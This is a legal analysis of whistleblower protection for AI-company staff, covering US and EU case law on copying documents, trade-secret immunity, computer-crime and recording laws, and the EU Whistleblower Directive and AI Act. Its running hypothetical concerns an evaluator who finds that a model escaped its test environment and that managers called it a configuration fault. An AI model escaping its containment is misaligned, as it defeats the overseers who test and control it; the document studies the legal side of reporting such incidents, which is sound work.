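But the distinction does help a jury identify what provoked the dismissal. Curtiss-Wright already knew about the 1,800 pages, and it fired Quinlan only after her lawyers had used the appraisal. This suggests that the company objected more to the use than to the copying. It could also have decided that repeated copying was worse than a single instance, so the order of events does not prove retaliation.

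In 2012 an appeals court upheld the finding that Curtiss-Wright was liable to Quinlan, but ruled that the trial judge had misinstructed the jury about her future lost earnings, so the size of her award was not final. Her case also did not create a general right to take documents. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), Justice Patterson of the state's Supreme Court wrote that Quinlan had not endorsed self-help as an alternative to the legal process, and repeated the earlier warning that "the risk of self-help is high". The Quinlan decision also gives no immunity from criminal charges.

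The distinction does little to protect an employee who has copied a document but not yet given it to anyone, because the New Jersey court allowed Curtiss-Wright to punish the taking itself. An employee may therefore be most exposed after copying a document and before reporting.

### Searches, bulk copying and reports to government

Dennis O'Day was an engineer at a McDonnell Douglas helicopter plant in Arizona. The evening after the company refused him a promotion, he went back and searched his supervisor's office. He found a file marked "personal/sensitive" in a closed desk drawer, and in it was a handwritten list ranking employees for layoff. He copied the list and later showed it to a colleague who was due to lose his job. The company laid O'Day off a month later, and he sued for age discrimination.

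O'Day said he wanted to preserve evidence, and he had some reason to worry that it would be lost. The company regularly destroyed papers of this kind. By the time of the lawsuit, the handwritten list was gone, and the company could produce only a typed and somewhat altered version.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona and California, still held that the law did not protect the search. Kozinski wrote that preserving evidence did not explain why O'Day had shown the list to a colleague, or why he had copied layoff records when nobody had told him he might be laid off. The court did not want to encourage employees "to rifle through confidential files" in case something proved useful later.

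Mary Cafasso, a scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, weakened her legal position mainly by copying so much material. After learning that her job would end, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data while preparing a case under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered. According to *General Dynamics Survives FCA, Retaliation Appeals* (Brown, 2011), she alleged that the company had tried to conceal the development of military technology.

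The data Cafasso copied included trade secrets, confidential legal messages and a patent application under a government secrecy order. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al*, the trial judge, Wake (2009), ruled for the company on her retaliation claim and on its counterclaim that she had broken her confidentiality agreement.

The Ninth Circuit agreed in March 2011, objecting to the "wholesale stripping of a company's confidential documents" (National Law Review, *In Ninth Circuit, Whistleblowers Not Exempt From Confidentiality Agreements*, 2011). But the court did not rule out protecting a whistleblower who took particular documents for a good reason. Someone relying on this exception would have to explain why she reasonably needed to remove the documents, which is very hard to do for 11 gigabytes of data.

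Two other cases are more encouraging for people who report to government. Matthew Vannoy complained internally about misuse of the expenses system at Celanese, a chemical company, and took his concerns to the Internal Revenue Service. He had sent company documents to his personal email account, including a file with the Social Security numbers of about 1,600 current and former employees. Celanese fired him, and he brought a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

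A Labor Department judge rejected Vannoy's claim without a full hearing, but the department's Administrative Review Board revived it in *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011). The Board noted that Congress had set up programmes to reward people who bring inside information to the government, and that those programmes conflict with strict company secrecy rules. It asked the judge to decide whether Vannoy's documents were the kind of information Congress wanted and whether the way he transferred them was protected. The Board held that a breach of a confidentiality policy does not automatically end the case, but it did not hold that every copy made for a regulator is lawful.

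Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego online bank BofI, copied bank records, gave information to federal regulators, and later sued the bank for retaliation. BofI brought its own claims against him over the documents. Erhart argued that enforcing his confidentiality agreement in these circumstances would violate public policy, because the law encourages people to report suspected wrongdoing by banks.

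In 2017 a federal judge in California refused to throw out that defence before trial. The judge wanted to examine what Erhart had taken and whether he reasonably needed it, so *Erhart v. BofI* is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's criticism of indiscriminate copying. An employee can use this kind of public-policy defence against the employer's claims, but she still has to prove her own retaliation case. In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million in his retaliation case.

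An auditor who copies the records he was checking is easier to defend than an engineer who searches a manager's desk. Safety evaluators are more like auditors, because their job requires them to read many of the relevant records. However, the log of a model's escape may be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a bank's accounts, and a court could reasonably give that risk considerable weight.

### Copying that the employer discovers later

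An employer sometimes fires someone for an unlawful reason and learns only afterwards that she had copied documents. It can't have fired her for something it didn't know about, but it may argue that she should get nothing because it could have fired her for the copying.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995). Christine McKennon sued the newspaper publisher for age discrimination after it dismissed her. Under questioning, she admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents as "insurance" in case she lost her job. The court held that her copying did not cancel the publisher's liability for discrimination but could limit her remedies.

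If the employer proves it would have fired the employee for the copying, it normally does not have to take her back or pay for her future lost earnings. It still owes back pay, but only from the unlawful dismissal until the day it found out about the copying.

O'Day benefited from this rule even though the court thought he had behaved badly. McDonnell Douglas learned about his search only during the lawsuit. Kozinski held that the company could use the search to limit any award, but that O'Day could still try to prove discrimination.

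The majority let the company limit the award by showing that it would more likely than not have fired the person anyway. The company showed this with a statement from a human resources representative, a written rule against taking company property, and what the court called common sense. It did not have to show that it had fired anyone else for a similar search. Judge Fletcher dissented, arguing that a company already shown to have discriminated should have to provide clear and convincing evidence, because otherwise it could too easily make this claim after the fact.

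For an engineer with unvested shares, losing reinstatement and future pay could remove most of the value of winning. Timing also matters under McKennon. A company that discovers the email to her home account before firing her can cite it as the reason and perhaps defeat her claim entirely, but one that discovers it a year after firing her can usually only reduce what she gets.

### The evaluator's four choices

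The table applies the Niswander factors to the evaluator who found that a model had escaped its test environment. A California court would not have to use these factors, since they come from a discrimination case in another part of the country, but it would probably ask similar questions because the Ninth Circuit also considers whether the employee behaved reasonably.

| Factor | A: notes from memory | B: one incident report emailed home | C: the whole incident folder | D: an executive's mailbox |
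|---|---|---|---|---|
| How she obtained it | She saw the events in her normal work | She could read the report at work | She could open the folder, but took files she had not read | She searched messages that her work no longer required her to see |
| Who received it | Nobody | Nobody else, but it has left company systems | Nobody else, but it has left company systems | Nobody |
| What it contains | Her account, perhaps with some technical secrets | The most relevant document, perhaps with security details | Strong evidence, but also the flaw, colleagues' messages and unrelated incidents | She can't know until she looks; it could include legal advice |
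| Why she did it | To remember what happened | To have proof if the company denies it | To let an outsider check her account | To find out what management knew |
| Company policy | May cover private notes that contain company information | Probably forbids the transfer | Probably forbids the transfer | Probably forbids the search, despite the leftover access |
| Lawful alternative | Notes leaving out technical secrets | Notes, or a report that tells the state which document to request | A report that identifies the folder | A report that says whose messages to request |

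**Variant A** is fairly clearly the safest. The court in Niswander specifically suggested taking notes instead of handing over files, though it had in mind notes about a supervisor's treatment of an employee, not a security flaw. If the evaluator wrote down the commands that let the model escape, the company could object that she had taken its secrets in a different form. She needs the dates, events and names of the people involved much more than the commands.

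The outcome in **variant B** is a guess. The report is directly relevant, she came across it in her job, and she took only one document, so her case looks more like Kempcke than Niswander. Her notes would also be a poor substitute for the report, since managers have already heard that the escape was a configuration fault and could say she had misunderstood.

On the other hand, the evaluator has not yet given the report to a lawyer or a regulator, and a personal email account is not secure. A judge who shared McKeague's view would probably rule against her if she could have told the state where to find the report. She could answer that the report might be gone before the state looked for it. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the full versions of documents that companies publish in redacted form, so it may not cover an internal incident report. Her case would be stronger if she could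 show that the company had a deletion schedule or that a manager had talked about removing the file.

In **variant C** she would probably lose protection for the copying. She took a single folder, far less than Cafasso's 11 gigabytes, and the logs could be the only way to test her account. But she hasn't read everything she took, so she can't explain why she needed each part. The files on unrelated incidents are especially hard to defend. She might say they show a pattern, as Quinlan said of her 1,800 pages, but she can't know that without having read them. *The Purloined Letter* (2018), a paper by the employers' law firm Littler, warns that documents taken in this way often don't prove what the employee expects.

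A court might treat the logs separately from the other files, but that would not help her if the company could show that it would have fired her for those files alone.

**Variant D** is the weakest, and this is the firmest prediction. Permission to open a mailbox for one task is unlikely to protect someone who uses it to investigate her boss, even if she copies nothing. The evaluator could argue that she did not break in, because nobody had withdrawn her access. But O'Day did not break in either, since he was allowed into the building at night, and the court counted Niswander's search against her even though she properly had all her files at home.

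An accidental click, such as the one Jasmine Wang describes, involves no search, so it is closer to the case of an employee who receives a confidential memo by mistake.

Even in variant D, the evaluator would keep her protection for a separate, lawful report to the Attorney General. If she based it only on what she had learned in her normal work, the company would have to prove that it would have fired her for the search even if she had not made the report. This would be easier to prove if the company had fired other people for opening mailboxes, and harder if it had known about the leftover access for months and done nothing until she complained.

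## Lawsuits and prosecutions for taking records

An engineer who takes records risks being fired, sued by the company and, in some cases, charged with a crime. Whistleblower laws mostly deal with retaliation at work, so they don't automatically block a lawsuit or prosecution. Her reasons for taking the records matter a great deal to some of these claims but are irrelevant to others.

| Claim | What the company or prosecutor must prove | Whether a good motive helps |
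|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | She broke a promise, for example by removing files | Only if a court finds that enforcing the promise would violate public policy |
| Trade-secret misappropriation | She improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret | Only if the federal immunity applies |
| Theft of trade secrets (federal crime) | She meant someone other than the owner to profit from the secret | Usually |
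| Economic espionage (federal crime) | She intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit | Usually |
| Federal computer crime | She got into a computer or file that was off limits to her | No |
| California computer crime | She took or used data without permission | Not for the basic offence |
| Theft of documents | She unlawfully took someone else's property | Sometimes, if she honestly believed she had a right to it |
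| Secret recording | She recorded a private conversation without the consent the law requires | Rarely |

### Contracts and trade secrets

Breach of contract is usually the easiest claim to prove. The company wouldn't have to prove that the evaluator in variant B meant any harm by emailing herself the incident report. It might struggle to show that one email cost it money, but it could still ask a court to order her to return the file. Her best defence would be the public-policy argument that Charles Erhart used against his bank.

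A company can also sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, or a similar California law, if someone acquires a trade secret by improper means or discloses it without permission. The company must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, and an embarrassing incident report may not meet that test. Knowing that a model escaped may be of little use to a rival, but the design of the test environment could save the rival months of work. If the company wins, the court can order the engineer to pay damages, plus up to twice that amount if she acted wilfully and maliciously.

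The federal crime of stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison, but it is harder to prove. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, prosecutors must show that the person knew or intended that the owner would be harmed, which could be easy because exposing a hidden failure usually harms the company. They must also show that the person intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. An engineer who gives an incident report to a regulator normally has no such intention. A prosecutor might argue that a whistleblower reward is such a benefit, but the immunity described below should cover a confidential report to the agency that pays it.

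Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. The person must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agent, but does not need to have an economic motive.

### The immunity for confidential disclosures

The immunity that Congress created for whistleblowers in 2016 is in section 1833(b) of the same chapter. The law firm Troutman quotes its purpose as making sure that employers cannot "bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for trade-secret theft. The main version has three conditions:

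- **The disclosure must be in confidence.** Posting the report online doesn't qualify, even if a regulator reads it there.
- **It must go to a government official or a lawyer.** The official can be federal, state or local, and the information can reach them "directly or indirectly", which seems to let a lawyer or another intermediary pass it on. A member of Congress fits this wording more easily than SB 53's "federal authority". A journalist, METR and the European AI Office do not fit it.
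- **Its only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.** She doesn't have to be right about the violation. But the word "solely" gives the company an opening if she also wanted the documents for a pay dispute or a new job, and a warning about a danger that breaks no law falls outside the immunity altogether.

The Act also protects people who disclose secrets in a court filing made under seal, which keeps the filing from the public. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

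Someone who meets the conditions for immunity is not civilly or criminally liable for the disclosure under any federal or state trade-secret law. The immunity can defeat a claim even when the company relies only on state law, according to *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, by lawyers at Venable.

The immunity does not cover breach of contract, computer crime or the general law of property. It also applies to disclosing a secret but does not mention copying one. A company could therefore argue that the evaluator in variant B acquired a secret improperly when she emailed it home, before any lawyer saw it. If courts accepted that argument, the immunity would protect people much less, since they often need to copy a record before they can hand it over. Congress also added that the immunity does not excuse acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful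 access of material by unauthorized means". This is a particular problem for the evaluator in variant D, who searched a mailbox.

Employers' confidentiality agreements have to mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that doesn't give an employee this notice can still sue her, but it can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from her under the Act.

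### Using the immunity early in a case

*Unum Group v. Loftus* was the first reported decision to apply the immunity. In September 2016 lawyers at the insurer Unum interviewed Timothy Loftus, a director in its disability insurance business, during an internal investigation of its claims practices. Over the next eight days cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes and bags of documents. He also took his company laptop, which he returned in October. According to the law firm Orrick, he said he had taken the documents to keep them from being destroyed while investigations were pending.

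In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Unum sued Loftus for misappropriating trade secrets and for conversion, the civil claim for wrongfully taking someone's property. Loftus asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had given the documents to his lawyer to report and investigate a violation of law. Judge Hillman refused. At that early stage a judge has to accept the company's version of the facts, and Unum's complaint did not establish what Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had all of it or whether Loftus had other plans for it. Hillman also found it unclear what violation Loftus suspected.

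Hillman left open whether Loftus had immunity. But other whistleblowers are likely to have the same difficulty, because a company's complaint will rarely prove that the person it is suing acted for a single, lawful purpose.

Hillman then granted Unum most of what it wanted on the conversion claim, without ruling on the secrets. He ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy their copies and state under oath whether anyone else had received them. He thought this would do Loftus little harm, because Loftus could request the documents if he ever sued. Loftus had not yet filed a whistleblower case, and the documents included an unknown amount of customers' health information.

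CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) argues that Hillman misread the law, because Congress wanted to spare whistleblowers the expense and strain of defending such a lawsuit at all. This objection is strong, because an immunity that can be proved only after months of litigation does little for an engineer who can't afford it. But if Hillman had dismissed the case, anyone could have ended a trade-secret lawsuit by claiming to have given everything to a lawyer. A judge could deal with both problems by inspecting the documents privately and deciding the immunity question first. Sending the documents to the court rather than straight back to Unum did at least preserve them.

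The immunity did protect a dismissed manager in a 2018 Pennsylvania case, which Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes. She had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer accused her of giving its trade secrets to her lawyer. Her position was much stronger than Loftus's because her lawsuit was already under way and she had made the disclosure under a court order. The evaluator's position would be closer to Loftus's if her lawyer held a folder of logs and had not yet reported anything to the state.

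### Computer crime

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that employees do not exceed their access by opening permitted files for a forbidden reason, rejecting an argument that prosecutors had used. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, but he had not committed this crime because he could use the database for his work. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they get into files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their reasons.

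This makes a federal computer charge unlikely in variants B and C, because the evaluator could open everything she copied. In variant D, it helps her that she still had technical access to the mailbox. But the court did not decide whether only technical barriers count or whether a contract or policy can also put a file off limits. If the company's rules clearly ended her permission when the earlier task ended, a prosecutor could argue that the mailbox was off limits even though she could still open it. *Van Buren* would not help an engineer who logged in with a colleague's password after the company had fired her, however good her cause.

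California's law, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader because it applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes, copies or uses data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), which involved a police officer who passed database records to a private investigator, the Ninth Circuit held that someone who logs in with a valid password can still break this law. A state appeals court had read the law more narrowly in *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), where an officer had looked up celebrities on a police computer. It thought the law was aimed at hacking, not at employees who misuse a system they are allowed to use.

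If the broader view is right, the evaluator could commit a crime in California by emailing the report home, even though she was allowed to read it at work. The law exempts acts reasonably necessary to someone's job, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a private copy kept in case the company lies. The company could also sue her under the same section.

### An indictment for taking evidence

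*State v. Saavedra* shows that employees can face criminal charges for taking documents even when the documents are evidence in their own lawsuits. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk at a New Jersey school board, sued the board for discrimination and retaliation. Her lawyer then produced several hundred board documents that she had taken without permission. Some were originals, and some contained sensitive information about pupils and their families. The board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct.

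Saavedra argued that this was unfair because the New Jersey courts had protected Joyce Quinlan, who also copied documents for a discrimination case. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 2015 and let the prosecution continue, because the test it had used for Quinlan applied to employment claims, not criminal charges. The court did not decide whether Saavedra was guilty, and she could still tell a jury that she honestly believed she had a right to take the documents.

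An AI engineer would be in a better position than Saavedra in some ways, because official misconduct is a charge for public servants and copying a log leaves the original in place. But California has its own trade-secret theft crime, which can include unauthorised copying by someone in a position of trust. Unlike the federal crime, it doesn't require that anyone profit. A person can be guilty if she means to appropriate the secret "to his or her own use or to the use of another". Whether keeping a copy as proof counts as use is open to argument, and an engineer could spend a lot on lawyers before a court decided.

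### Secret recordings

Federal law generally lets people secretly record a conversation they are part of, but California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. If the evaluator secretly recorded a meeting where her manager told her to drop the subject, she would probably not break federal law, but in California she could face up to a year in jail, and the manager could sue her for $5,000 or more. In New York, where one person's consent is enough, the same recording would normally be legal.

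A conversation isn't confidential if the people in it should expect someone to record it, as when a video call displays a recording notice. California also lets people record to get evidence of a few serious crimes, such as extortion, bribery and violent felonies, but a misleading safety report isn't one of them. An illegal recording might also be of little use, because California generally bars such recordings as evidence in civil cases.

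Recording a conversation between other people is more serious. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with using a hidden device to intercept conversations. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, the day before it fired the three safety researchers. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Free Press Journal incorrectly reported that the arrest came before the firings.

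The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Saudi Man Arrested For Bugging OpenAI Office* (2026). Prosecutors say that investigators found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and that Alfozan was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family about the kingdom's AI plans, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in late November, but KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported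 that the government wanted him back in custody.

The lack of a proven motive may not help Alfozan much at trial. Prosecutors have charged him with interception, not espionage, and they can prove interception without showing why he wanted the recordings. An engineer who hid a recorder in the same room to catch executives covering up an accident could face the same charge.

### Agreements that cannot silence a report

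Companies sometimes rely on contracts that they could not enforce in court. The clearest limit on such contracts is Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act even if the company has never used the clause. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering contractor, for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without approval. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, for exit agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower reward.

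This matters for OpenAI, which was also private when whistleblowers complained to the SEC about its agreements. In a letter that became public in July 2024, they alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get its consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities. According to LawAI, the exit terms banned criticism for life, even when it relied on facts that were already public.

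By then OpenAI had removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the ones they had signed, but not those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. It did this in May 2024, after the dispute over Daniel Kokotajlo's equity. The changes let former staff criticise the company but did not permit anyone to publish an incident report. OpenAI answered the SEC complaint by saying that its whistleblower policy already protected lawful disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company.

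Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so a company could still enforce the same agreement against someone who gave the records to a newspaper. California law goes further for some exit agreements. Since 2022, employers there generally can't use them to stop people from disclosing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful, and the law doesn't limit whom they may tell. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, so it is uncertain how a court would treat the disclosure of a misleading safety report. Employers can still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts.

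LawAI points out that an agreement can frighten people into silence even if a judge might refuse to enforce it. An engineer who gets a threatening letter has to pay a lawyer to find out whether the agreement is enforceable.

### Copying for a rival or a foreign state

Most recent criminal and civil cases over AI secrets involve people who allegedly wanted to use the information. The most prominent defendant is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The Justice Department alleged in 2024 that he had moved confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. A jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August 2026, the trial judge threw out part of the conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

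The judge left the theft conviction in place but acquitted Ding of espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and it was not enough to prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing against the rest of the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The ruling shows that connections with foreign companies do not by themselves prove an intention to help a foreign state.

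Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that former employees, including Chang Liu, had taken secrets about its hardware to OpenAI. OpenAI disputes this and has made a similar accusation. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an unnamed employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them on his last day. OpenAI says he also presented its product plans to Apple's leaders. Apple denies the claims and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers.

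Liu's case is civil, and no trial is likely before October 2027, but it has already affected other staff. OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets in the meantime, and to let experts copy the devices of 14 employees who might hold Apple data.

If the evaluator in variant C downloaded an incident folder, the transfer might look much like the one OpenAI alleges. The folder's contents could help her, since incident logs are of little use in making a product, but what she did next would matter even more. A prompt, confidential report to the Attorney General would be good evidence that she wasn't trying to profit, and would give her a chance at the immunity if she suspected a violation of law. If she kept the folder for months and then joined a rival, she would struggle to persuade a jury that she had meant to report it, even if she had.

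Those facts could protect her from a charge of trade-secret theft or espionage, but they would not be a complete defence to the other claims. The download itself could have broken her contract, whoever she meant to give the files to, and it could also have violated California's computer-crime law. A prosecutor who believed she was acting in the public interest might not charge her, and a judge might give her a lighter sentence, but she would have no right to either.

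## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

An engineer employed in the European Union who reports a breach of EU law is generally not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. American law does not clearly offer this protection. The United Kingdom has no such rule, but British law protects some reports that California law would not, including a few to journalists.

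### Who can report, and what

The EU rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own laws, so an engineer in Dublin would sue her employer under Irish law. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive and AI, write that all member states had passed such laws by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found weaknesses in several of those laws, including in their protection against retaliation.

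The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees and suppliers' staff. It also covers former employees, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives whom the company might punish in the whistleblower's place.

The breach can also be at another organisation that the person deals with through work. A researcher employed in Europe by an external evaluator would therefore probably have protection if she reported an AI company whose models she tests. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same protection to the proposed American law.

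The engineer must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach in one of the areas the directive lists, such as product safety, data protection or network security. She can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. Conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach.

The directive does not protect reports of a danger if the conduct behind it neither breaks nor undermines an EU rule, so it is narrower than SB 53 in this respect. Member states can extend this protection. Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters, also protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not the company has broken a law.

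### Reporting inside, outside and in public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months after that to tell the person who made it what they are doing about it. Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and the person reporting doesn't fear retaliation, but an engineer can instead go straight to the authority her country has chosen. That authority must also respond within three months, or six in justified cases. People who report to the relevant EU bodies get the same protection.

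Article 15 protects someone who goes public in three situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She reasonably believes the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it could do irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to work, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is involved.

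Koivula and Koch's guide suggests that an unanswered internal report is enough for the first of these, but the directive also requires a report to an authority.

These conditions partly answer Joshua Achiam's objection to the "Right to Warn" letter, which left each employee to decide when other channels had failed. Under Article 15, an engineer who has heard nothing from the authority by the deadline knows that the condition is met. The other two situations still depend on her judgement. If a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, she has a fairly good case that the damage would be irreversible, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Her case is weaker if the company can switch the model off.

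If the company punishes her, she has to prove only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must show that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her. She can't sign away her EU rights in an employment contract or an arbitration agreement.

### Liability for taking the information

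Article 21 treats disclosing information and obtaining it separately. Under its second paragraph, someone who reports in line with the directive does not violate any duty of confidentiality if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection does not override the law on classified information or on lawyers' confidential advice.

Under the third paragraph, she is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information she reports, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". In that case, national criminal law applies.

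According to the directive's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, the immunity is meant to cover someone who copies documents she can lawfully read, or takes them off the premises in breach of her contract. It is also meant to cover someone who opens a colleague's emails, or files she doesn't normally use, if this raises only a question of civil or employment law. The preamble gives hacking and physical trespass as examples of crimes.

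Immunity under Article 21(3) depends mostly on whether obtaining the document was a crime, whereas American judges weigh several factors. Outcomes should therefore be easier to predict, but they vary with the criminal law of the country concerned. If a country treats copying a work file without permission as theft, the exception for crimes could remove most of the protection.

In 2016 a Luxembourg court convicted Raphaël Halet of theft from his employer and fraudulent access to a data system after he gave a journalist 16 documents from his workplace. The EU's Whistleblower Directive did not yet exist, but offences like these could still fall within its exception for "self-standing" criminal offences. The directive does not define "self-standing", and the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the term.

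The immunity under Article 21(3) has two other limits. It covers only information that the person goes on to report or lawfully publish, and the person remains liable for acts that were unnecessary for revealing the breach. Someone who takes an entire folder may therefore have no immunity for the irrelevant files, whether they report those files or keep them. However, a crime committed in taking a document does not automatically remove the protection for the report itself.

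The directive also protects a wider range of trade secret disclosures than the American immunity, which covers only confidential ones. Disclosing a trade secret in a report is lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions, and so is disclosing one publicly in a way that satisfies Article 15. An authority that receives the secret may use it only as needed to follow up the report.

### Breaches of the AI Act

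Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied the directive to people who report breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, an engineer had to show that her concern also fell within an area the directive already covered, such as product safety, although AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law.

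The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act just before that date. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date. But the amendments changed what there is to report by postponing the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, to December 2027 or August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, they have also banned certain systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

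Staff at frontier developers lose little from the postponement, because the duties on companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 2(8) is a bigger problem for them, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. Many of the most alarming incidents so far have happened during tests or internal use.

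#### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel for insiders. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all anonymously. The 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's remit to more systems built on a company's own models and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines, so it can act on more of the reports it receives.

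The Office has promised to acknowledge reports within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle them, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, reported that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, describes a separate tool through which any member of the public can complain, but not anonymously.

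An employer may still be able to identify someone who reports anonymously to the AI Office. If only four people opened an incident report and one of them emailed it home, the company may be able to identify the source on its own.

#### Staff of American companies

Staff of an American company can have EU protection if EU law governs their employment. METR describes the protected group as employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch would also include someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract, and note that citizenship doesn't matter. An American engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office should therefore qualify, while an Irish engineer with a Californian contract in San Francisco normally would not.

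People in California can still use the AI Office's tool, but the Office can't protect them from retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out. AIWI suggests that some might get protection by reporting separately to the SEC if the company misled investors. A Californian who uploads an incident report to the Office's tool also lacks the American trade-secret immunity, so she may be relying entirely on the Office to keep her name secret.

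### Guja, Halet and the right to free expression

The European Convention on Human Rights gives whistleblowers some protection even if the directive doesn't cover them. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention, is separate from the EU, and its rulings also bind the United Kingdom. People bring cases to the court against governments, not employers, usually after losing in their national courts.

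Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office dismissed Iacob Guja, the head of its press department, after he gave a newspaper two letters that appeared to show political interference in criminal justice. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Moldova had violated his freedom of expression and awarded him €10,000 in damages. The office dismissed him again after the judgment, and in 2018 the court found another violation.

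The European Court of Human Rights applies six criteria that come from Guja's case and that it has since refined. *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a guide by the court's staff, lists them as the channel the person used, whether the information was authentic, whether she acted in good faith, the public interest in the information, the harm the disclosure caused and how severe the punishment was. No single criterion automatically decides the case. Going public is normally a last resort, but someone can bypass her managers if they are unlikely to act or likely to retaliate.

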